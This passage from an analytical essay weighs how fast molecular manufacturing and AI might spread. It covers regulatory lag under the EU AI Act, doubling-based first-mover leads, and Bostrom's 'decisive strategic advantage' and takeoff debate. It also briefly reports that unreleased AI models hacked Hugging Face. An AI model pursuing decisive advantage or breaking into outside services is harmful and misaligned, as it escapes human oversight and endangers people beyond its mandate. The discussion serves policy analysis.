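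Some harms take longer than a year to study. Rejeski's *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier* cites an estimate that thorough safety testing of 190 nanomaterials already in production would take between 34 and 53 years and cost almost $1.2 billion. More laboratories could presumably speed up the testing, but not the onset of a disease that takes twenty years to appear.

Governments have still done better than the dilemma suggests. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that rich democracies have controlled many technological risks well, often because scientists already understood how the harm would occur. Before anyone builds a new kind of factory, scientists can work out how much energy it will use and what its known pollutants will do, since even disruptive innovation doesn't change the chemistry. Even so, governments often acted late. For example, they let millions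 of dirty cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers cut emissions. Parson counts such late action as a success only if the environment can recover.

Harms are harder to foresee when they depend on how people choose to use a technology. Phoenix could estimate how much heat a nanofactory would give off, but not what its owners would make. He told Rawstern that he worried about cameras the size of a grain of sand, which people could make by the thousand for a few cents and use to spy on each other.

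Governments could also lose control of nanofactories quickly. Officials can know where every nanofactory is while only a few exist, but once they are common, a smuggler needs to get only one across the border to supply a black market. If each one can copy itself in twelve hours, a single nanofactory could become a thousand in five days.

### How long laws and treaties take

Phoenix concluded in 2003 that if the nanofactory followed the first fabricator within months, "there won't be time for reactive policy-making". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* calls the general difficulty the "pacing problem", meaning that legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change.

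The European Union's AI Act is useful for measuring the delay because it was already under way when generative AI became popular. Its main dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | – |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
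| Duties begin for makers of the most advanced models | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Rules begin for high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models five years and three months after the proposal, about 21 times as long as Phoenix's three months. It can now demand access to a model, require its maker to reduce risks, or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

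Writing the rules took only a small part of that time. The original proposal had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, according to Linklaters' *European Parliament reaches deal on AI Act*. National governments added some in their December 2022 draft, as the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* describes. Then, in April 2023, a small group of members of the European Parliament agreed on new rules for generative AI in 11 days, according to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023). They worked this quickly partly because they already had a bill to add the rules to. Negotiation, formal adoption and the time allowed for preparation took another three years and three months.

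Gallup found that by August 2026, more than half of American employees used AI at work at least occasionally, but only 16% used it daily. If Europeans used it at similar rates, the Commission got its powers after AI had spread widely but before most workers used it daily.

Treaties can take much longer, even when the harm is well known. Armies had used poison gas in the First World War, yet countries negotiated for 12 years before the Conference on Disarmament adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The countries had to agree on, among other things, how to check compliance. The convention entered into force in April 1997, nearly 17 years after the talks began.

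The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. By mid-2026 it had 21 signatories, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the EU. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

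Officials can act much faster in an emergency, as drug regulators did with the COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. But those regulators already had decades of experience with vaccines and the legal power to approve them. A government facing its first nanofactory would have neither unless it had prepared.

### Reasons not to rush

Early rules may fit the technology badly. The AI Act's first draft ran to 108 pages and contained the word "chatbot" once. If governments had believed Phoenix's forecast in 2003, they might have written detailed laws for diamond nanofactories, which still do not exist. Phoenix warned that "panicked or simplistic policy will be worse than useless". Parson cites lawmakers' attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which they worded so clumsily that researchers easily got round them.

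Society may also have more time to adjust than he thought. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to spread, firms and governments can find many of its harms while relatively few people depend on it. Hospitals could keep their old procedures as a backup, for example, and schools could change how they examine students. Each correction would make the next stage of adoption safer.

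The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar case in *Social Implications of Nanotech*. He suggests that machines able to make many kinds of product might become common before any of them could copy themselves, so people would have adapted to most of the change by the time self-copying machines arrived. He also estimates that manufacturing makes up only about 15% of the cost of most consumer goods, and that physical equipment accounts for about a third of that. On those figures, free factories would make ordinary goods only about 5% cheaper. This is a good answer to predictions of sudden abundance, but it hardly applies to goods that nobody can make today, such as Phoenix's tiny cameras.

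In *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complains that Drexler shows what advanced nanotechnology could do but never explains why it should arrive suddenly. He guesses that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no sign of acceleration, so one to three centuries remained. A reader replied that advanced AI could speed this up. But even if the first fabricator were two centuries away, we still wouldn't know how long the transition would take afterwards. Hanson's stronger point is that the many useful stages along the way would give people practice with earlier versions.

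Waiting also means going without the technology's benefits. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth $100 billion a year, and a serious accident with it would cost $2 trillion. If a year's delay cuts the chance of the accident from 10% to 4%, it saves $120 billion on average and costs $100 billion in lost benefits. If a second year cuts the chance only from 4% to 3%, it saves $20 billion on average and costs another $100 billion. Only the first year of delay is worthwhile, although nobody would know the probabilities so exactly.

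Waiting for complete evidence is still unsafe. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a flaw in a widely used automated share-trading tool. Regulators might prevent large losses by acting early on limited information, whereas a better-informed response could come too late.

### When a slow start ends suddenly

A single obstacle can slow a technology's spread for years. Meanwhile, designs accumulate and demand rises, so use may grow very quickly once the obstacle is gone. Britain's combined-cycle gas plants took 41 years to go from prototype to first sales, then only five to reach widespread use. An official judging by the first 41 years would have badly underestimated how fast the plants would spread in the next five.

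Molecular manufacturing could follow the same pattern. If designers completed 500 products a year during a ten-year wait for a working nanofactory, 5,000 would be ready when it arrived. Phoenix told selenite0 that he hoped earlier products would inspire people to prepare, but he expected people to get used to the current pace and assume that nothing could happen faster.

A fictional scenario from the Foresight Institute describes a transition that happens largely in secret. A Japanese laboratory builds the first device for assembling molecules and announces impressive results, but doesn't reveal its methods. Public life goes on much as before. European and American laboratories soon build their own devices, also in secret, and commercial rivalry turns into an arms race. Military planners find that defences are possible in principle, "but not in time".

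The British gas plants are better evidence for a backlog of demand than for a backlog of designs. Engineers had already tested the plant designs in other countries, whereas 5,000 nanofactory products would be untested, and Kaehler would expect many of them to fail. A transition is therefore most likely to finish suddenly when the technology already works and the only obstacle is a law, a high price or a missing part.

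### Keeping a prototype inside the company

The companies that build a technology can also choose to delay its spread. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful models could be released safely. They and others in the field were debating whether to keep the most advanced future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

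If a company keeps a working model to itself for two years, the transition interval becomes two years longer. Whether anyone else gets more time to prepare depends on what they know:

*warning time = transition interval − time the prototype stays secret*

Suppose a model would reach widespread use one year after its first working version if the company released it immediately. Holding the model back for two years would extend that to three years, but people outside the company would get three years' warning only if the company announced the model at the start. If the company kept it secret until release, they would get one year's warning, or less if the company used the delay to fix faults that would have slowed adoption.

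Outsiders would also learn less about the effects of a model that few people had used. Meanwhile, the company would be using it, perhaps to build an even stronger one, so the product it eventually released could be a bigger surprise. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models had already affected people outside the companies. One proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and others hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

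Holding back a model can still be the right choice if the company has found a danger it doesn't know how to control. The delay gives its engineers more time, but governments and other firms get more time only if the company tells them what it has. European law now requires companies to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials can learn about a model before it is on sale.

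### Policies for short and long transitions

Some policies work only if governments have several years, while others could help within weeks if officials prepared them beforehand.

| Policy | Speed it can cope with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules triggered by a milestone | Weeks, if agreed in advance | May describe the wrong technology |
| Disclosure of prototypes | Months | Useless if nobody can act on the information |
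| Staged release | Months to years | Misses slow harms and needs control over copies |
| Deliberate slowing | Any, if developers comply | Postpones benefits |
| Stronger institutions | Any, if built early | Take years to build |

A rule can take effect when a technology reaches an agreed milestone. In 2005 Phoenix described three milestones for molecular manufacturing: the ability to assemble molecules precisely under digital control, a system that can build more systems like itself, and a factory that combines tiny parts into large products. He thought researchers had almost reached the first, but more than two decades later nobody has built a fabricator. A strict law triggered by the first milestone could therefore have taken effect decades too early. One triggered by the third could come too late, since in 2003 he expected a nanofactory only about three months after the first fabricator.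 Governments could instead require laboratories to report their work after the first milestone, and begin inspections and licensing at the second.

Phoenix also wanted every nanofactory to have built-in restrictions that limited it to approved designs. This suits a very short transition because every new factory would come with the restrictions, however fast the number grew. But a single factory without them could supply everyone who wanted to avoid the rules.

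Staged release means giving a technology to a small group first and expanding only if nothing serious goes wrong. It provides evidence about real use while the maker can still change the product. Staged release suits an AI model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it. It is much riskier with a nanofactory that can copy itself or an AI model that people can download. Six months of limited use would also reveal little about a harm that takes years to develop.

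Researchers have managed to slow their work deliberately when only a small community was doing it. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. Parson thinks such pauses were practical because public agencies paid for much of the research and the scientists knew each other. A pause would be harder to arrange among AI companies, which have private money and strong rivals. Even so, Mills reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on development. By contrast, in *Revolution in a Box*, an interview about its work, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted molecular manufacturing developed as fast as was safe and responsible, because it thought the only realistic alternative was irresponsible development. How rivals would respond to a pause depends largely on how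 far apart they are in development.

Laws made with little evidence also need to be easy to change. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests keeping rules flexible, or studying possible futures early enough to find out which rules people would accept. Parson would let expert agencies tighten, loosen or redirect controls as they learn. He admits that this would shift some power from elected politicians to officials. A legislature could limit that shift by setting the goals itself and giving each emergency power an end date.

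Agencies need enough skilled people to use such powers. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may have too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think-tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A government that waited for the first fabricator before recruiting might still be hiring three months later, when Phoenix expected the first nanofactory.

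*Nano Tomorrows*, a set of fictional scenarios from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, advises planners to look for responses that would work in several different futures. Disclosure to a capable regulator comes closest to doing so, because it provides some of the only warning available in a fast transition and helps officials write better rules in a slow one. Skilled agencies and adjustable laws are also useful at either speed. The usefulness of staged release and deliberate slowing depends much more on the technology and who controls it.

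Support for displaced workers can adapt to the speed of a transition without a forecast. Unemployment insurance pays out more as soon as more people lose their jobs, and less if the change is slow. But it usually lasts for months, while the Pennsylvania workers were still earning less after five years. Longer support, such as retraining or insurance against lower wages, would cost more, and governments would need to set it up before the layoffs began.

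## How transition speed affects competitors' chances of catching up

A fast transition makes being first more valuable. A lead gives a lasting advantage only if the leader can deploy the technology before the next developer has a working prototype.

Suppose one country builds a fabricator a year before its nearest rival. If Phoenix was right that a nanofactory would follow within three months, the leader would have one at least nine months before the rival had even a fabricator. If each of the sixty devices in between took a month to debug, the leader would still have four years of work left when the rival's fabricator started up. The rival could use those years to hire the leader's engineers, steal its designs or spend more.

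### Counting a lead in doublings

Once production systems can copy themselves, the useful measure of a lead is how many times the leader can double its capacity before the follower starts. If both begin with the same capacity and double it in time *d*, a lead of *L* gives:

*leader's capacity ÷ follower's capacity = 2^(L/d)*

With a three-month lead, the ratio between leader and follower is about 8,000 if the doubling time *d* is a week, 8 if it is a month and 1.2 if it is a year. The ratio stays the same as long as both sides keep doubling at that rate. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, applied the same rule to weapons in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, writing that each generation of self-copying machines a country missed would leave its forces at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage.

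The formula soon gives impossible answers. With weekly doubling, a year's lead would turn one ten-kilogram factory into 45 trillion tonnes of factories before the follower had built its first. Long before that, the leader would run short of materials or electricity, and the follower could start to close the gap. If each side has enough resources for 30 weekly doublings and the leader is 13 weeks ahead, the leader stops growing in week 30 with 8,000 times the follower's capacity. The ratio then halves every week, and by week 43 the two are equal. The leader stays ahead only if it uses its period of great superiority to stop the follower.

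Rivals rarely start with equal capacity. If capacity doubles every month, a follower that starts three months late can erase the leader's advantage by starting with eight times the capacity the leader started with. A follower can also overtake the leader by building a machine that doubles its capacity faster. If the leader doubles every 30 days and the follower every 25, the follower closes an eightfold gap in about 15 months.

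The gap can also widen if production speeds up as it grows. In the earlier example of robot factories, capacity takes a year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. A competitor with a one-year lead has twice its rival's capacity after three years, four times after four and a half, and about 45 times a little over a year later.

Theft and imitation shorten the lead. A spy who smuggled out one working nanofactory would reduce a lead of several years to the time the journey took. Either side might also attack before many doublings had happened. Gubrud thought that a country with poorer technology might secretly start arming first, and that an established power might strike when it saw a competitor growing quickly. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, adds that a country would find it nearly impossible to know how many weapons its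 neighbour could soon have. He says this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but could also tempt them to strike first.

### Drexler's warning and Gubrud's reply

Drexler feared that the first state with self-copying assemblers could build a decisive military force faster than any state had armed before, though perhaps not overnight.

Gubrud doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to do this. He expected the cost of a fabricator programme to rise steeply the earlier a country tried to finish it. If a fabricator cost $5 billion in a given year, and finishing each year sooner doubled the price, a country that wanted it four years sooner would have to pay $80 billion, while a rival that waited would pay $5 billion. Gubrud also thought that few governments would pay for such a head start unless they felt threatened, as the United States had when it began the Manhattan Project.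 So he expected several countries to reach molecular manufacturing at about the same time.

This part of his reply holds only if the transition is slow. Gubrud conceded that a country that made an all-out effort might gain a lead of a few years. A two-year lead is short in the car industry, but at one doubling a month it amounts to 24 doublings, which would put the leader ahead of its competitors by a factor of about 17 million.

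Gubrud's argument about nuclear weapons is stronger because it doesn't depend on the rival having nanofactories. A country with a thousand warheads can destroy its enemy's cities no matter how many nanofactories the enemy has. Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined, and doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large arsenal even then. He also thought elected leaders would find it abhorrent to start an unprovoked war.

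But Gubrud also described how a leader might eventually overcome nuclear deterrence. Self-copying machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population and produce interceptors in almost any number. Devices the size of tiny insects could get into missile bases and disable the weapons. He thought it implausible that any nation would ever be so far ahead, but he thought the fear of it would be enough to start an arms race. He did not find a race between equals reassuring either, since even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

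People now make a claim like Drexler's about AI. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Gubrud had already rejected that war as a guide to conflict between great powers because Iraq was a generation behind in technology and had no allies. But rapid AI progress could put even a great power a generation behind within a few years. In the essay's scenario, the military advances of the whole twentieth century happen in less than a decade. At that speed, a three-year lead would be worth at least thirty years of ordinary progress. The weaker side would still have its nuclear weapons, though, which Iraq did not have.

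### Bostrom on the speed of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard terms for this debate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other strengths would let it achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom asks whether the first project to build superintelligence would have this advantage. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), his answer depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff, his term for AI's transition from human level to superintelligence.

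In the past technology races Bostrom examined, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. If a takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will be partway through at once. The outcome is harder to predict when a takeoff lasts months or years. Bostrom thinks the leader could still win in that case if progress accelerates, because a project that starts just behind may be far less capable when the leader finishes. The robot factories above show the same effect.

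Four races between the United States and the Soviet Union fit his range. The last two columns apply the doubling formula to each lag to show how much more the same head start would matter for self-copying factories.

| Achievement | First | Second | Lag | Ratio if doubling takes a year | Ratio if it takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 months | 17 | over 500 trillion |
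| Hydrogen bomb test | US, November 1952 | USSR, August 1953 | 9 months | 1.7 | 500 |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months | 1.3 | 16 |
| Person in space | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 1 month | 1.1 | 2 |

The dates are open to argument, as with the car. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used a more limited design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test the full two-stage design until November 1955. The first American in space did not go into orbit, and the first American to orbit flew ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

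In a contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues instead that new technologies usually spread worldwide. He adds that a small group with better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, and generally earns more by selling its invention than by hoarding it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

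A 10,000-fold increase is just over 13 doublings. An economy of self-copying factories that doubled every week could grow that much in about three months, if materials lasted. At one doubling a year it would take about 13 years, and Christiano would almost certainly be right that others would catch up. A bigger project, spending $100 billion a year, would need only a hundredfold increase. One of Grace's readers objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole world, since it could aim to overpower only the world's armies. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than those armies.

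Others think a decisive lead is possible without a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from the Industrial Revolution, when growth was continuous and many countries took part. If AI makes everything happen 10 to 100 times as fast, he argues, a lead of between four months and three years could be decisive, because it would be worth about thirty years at the old pace. Kokotajlo later added a note, included in the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy, saying that the argument "made a big mistake". One difficulty is that leads may shrink as progress speeds up. If rivals also copy each other ten times as fast, a thirty-year lead shrinks to three years, and the leader has no greater relative advantage than before.

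### How quickly rivals have caught up

The United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Soviet scientists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, and spies inside the Manhattan Project had sent them details of the plutonium design, so the scientists could avoid many approaches that had already failed for the Americans.

The United States made little use of its four-year nuclear monopoly, partly because it could not build bombs quickly and had only about 50 by 1948. In the discussion of Grace's summary, one reader suggested that the country could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities at once and kept replacing its bombs. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled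 it. The second argument is probably the better one for the late 1940s, but it would be much weaker if the attacker could double its arsenal every week.

Copying a weapon is harder now than it was before the First World War, according to Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Back then, Germany took about three years to build ships similar to Britain's new battleship, HMS Dreadnought. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service about 12 years after the American F-22, despite extensive Chinese spying. Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are too complex to copy from blueprints alone, because much of the necessary knowledge lies in engineers' experience and in how companies organise their work, which spies can't get from stolen files.

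If they are right, a leader in molecular manufacturing would be fairly safe from imitation while the fabricator still depended on a few experts with special microscopes, but much less safe afterwards. A stolen nanofactory, unlike a stolen fighter jet, would give a rival most of what it needed to make more. The rival would lack only the skill to repair and improve it.

Regions that adopt a civilian technology later benefit surprisingly little from following others. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Anadon, 2018) studied 15 energy technologies, including bicycles, jet aircraft and nuclear power. It compared the formative phase, which comes before rapid growth, in the first markets, the regions that adopted next and the last regions to adopt. Only the last group showed a clear sign of saving time by learning from earlier adopters. Of the 13 technologies with enough data, eight grew faster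 in follower regions, but only five had a shorter formative phase there.

Bento and colleagues suggest that followers still have to train people, build institutions and adapt the technology to local conditions, and that this work is harder to speed up than the growth that follows. Their comparison across regions marks the end of the formative phase only roughly, at a tenth of the eventual number of units, because market data for the later regions do not exist. It also covers mostly peaceful adoption, in which followers had no urgent need to catch up. Nuclear power and jet aircraft passed through the formative phase unusually fast in their first markets. Bento and colleagues connect this speed with the Second World War, when price mattered little to buyers, and governments, firms and users wanted the same thing. A military race to copy a nanofactory would be more like those two cases than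 like the peaceful spread of a consumer product such as the washing machine.

In a slow transition, it may matter little who was first. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but his success did not change the balance of power, and every developed country now has electricity.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains power from a general-purpose technology more by spreading it through many industries than by inventing it or dominating the most advanced sector. Before the First World War, Germany had the best chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits American firms, which used new machine tools in far more trades, and colleges, which trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. He finds a similar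 pattern in the late twentieth century, when Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips but spread computing through its economy more slowly than the United States.

A country with an older version of a technology can gain more than the leader if it uses that version more widely. Suppose the leading country has a method that cuts costs by 30%, but only a tenth of its economy uses it, so its average costs fall by 3%. If a rival has an older version that saves 20%, and half its economy uses it, the rival's average costs fall by 10%. Ding's theory fits transitions that last decades, in which rivals have time to adopt the technology widely. It is much less reassuring for a country that expects an attack in the first year.

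### How close AI developers are

Competitors in AI are months apart. In late 2026 the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, was roughly three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap may be wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity.

The value of those months again depends on the speed of growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that the number of AI researchers at work could grow 25-fold a year, doubling about every two and a half months. At that rate, a three-month lead would give the leader a little more than twice the follower's research effort, and a six-month lead would give it five times as much. These advantages are useful but far smaller than the 8,000-to-1 advantage from weekly doubling.

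The real gap is probably longer than three months, because the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. If a company used such a model in its own research for nine months before releasing it, and its rivals had nothing similar, a three-month public gap would be a year's lead. At the same growth rate, that lead is a ratio of 25 to 1. A follower also needs computing power. If it has the same model as the leader but a tenth of the computing power, it can run only about a tenth as many copies.

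Whether such a lead lasts depends on what the leader gains from it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two competing economies, for a RAND report, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use it and in computing hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Meanwhile imitation tends to close both gaps. Leaving out hardware and outside influences, one can write the core of the model as:

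*yearly change in technology gap = b × use gap − a × technology gap*

*yearly change in use gap = r × technology gap − c × use gap*

Here *a* and *c* measure how fast each gap would close by itself, and *b* and *r* measure how much each gap widens the other. The gaps shrink if *b × r* is smaller than *a × c*, and grow if it is larger. Suppose the technology gap would close by 20% a year and the use gap by 30%, so *a × c* is 0.06. If *b* and *r* are both 0.2, *b × r* is 0.04 and the follower catches up. If *r* is 0.4 instead, *b × r* is 0.08 and the leader pulls away, though the gaps would take almost 19 years to double.

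Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values and found that the leader pulling away and followers catching up were both common enough to take seriously. A leader can pull away either through AI that rapidly improves itself or by spending its extra income on more hardware. Followers did much better when they acted while the gap was still small. The model assumes that AI can replace any worker and that its owners can rely on it, so the model probably overstates how easily a leader could turn better technology into economic power.

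Close competition also affects how careful developers are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that can use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. The trailing country waits until it has caught up if the countries are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. If it is both capable and very hostile, it may not wait. A lead too short to be decisive can therefore be dangerous, because it gives a strong rival a reason to take risks.

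### One programme for everyone

In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Treder proposed a way to prevent a race to develop molecular manufacturing. A single, closely guarded international programme would develop the technology and keep unrestricted nanofactories in secure places. It would then make restricted nanofactories, which could build only approved products, and offer them cheaply all over the world. A country that could already make its medicines, computers and solar collectors would have less reason to pay for a programme of its own.

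Treder argued in 2005 that the alternatives, a worldwide ban or government inaction, were worse. He thought a ban would fail because China, Europe and Japan all had active nanotechnology programmes, and better computers and microscopes would make the work easier every year. A ban would also give up the technology's benefits. If governments did nothing, he expected more countries to acquire molecular manufacturing than had acquired nuclear weapons. He also expected these countries to trade less with each other, and so have less to lose from a war.

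Cheap restricted factories would weaken the commercial motive for a rival programme much more than the military one. Suppose a country values an unrestricted nanofactory at $1 trillion, and its own programme would cost $50 billion and have an even chance of success. Without the international offer of a restricted factory, the country can expect to gain $450 billion from its programme. If the restricted factory is free and already provides $900 billion of that value, success would add only $100 billion, and the country can expect to break even. But if it values the forbidden products, mainly weapons, at $300 billion, it can still expect to gain $100 billion. The countries most worried about being attacked would value weapons most, so the offer would discourage them least, although they are the ones its designers most wanted to stop.

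The people running the international programme would also have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, since they alone would control unrestricted factories. They could misuse it, or one government could take it from them. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States and its allies could outvote it at the United Nations. Governments might be more willing to join if each large power had inspectors inside the programme and could veto changes to the restrictions, but those inspectors could pass secrets to their governments.

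Evasion becomes more likely as the factories spread. If a million people each try to break the restrictions with a one-in-a-million chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, and one is enough. Phoenix and Treder could reduce the danger by designing factories that destroy themselves when someone tampers with them, but the design would have to work before they distributed the first factory. Kaehler would expect a new security system to have faults, like any other new design.

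Verification may be the hardest problem. A secret nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, which inspectors can look for, and Treder says that nuclear programmes are easier to track than nanotechnology ones. According to Grace, Bostrom says that governments could easily monitor a very large AI project but might never find a small one kept secret from the start. One of Grace's readers adds that a country could defect from a shared AI project with little more than some stolen memory sticks.

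The single programme would be easiest to enforce while a fabricator still cost many billions, because any rival programme would need a staff and budget large enough that others might notice. Phoenix expected the price to fall until a company could afford one. Governments would have to agree on the programme years before that, when most would still doubt that a fabricator was possible.
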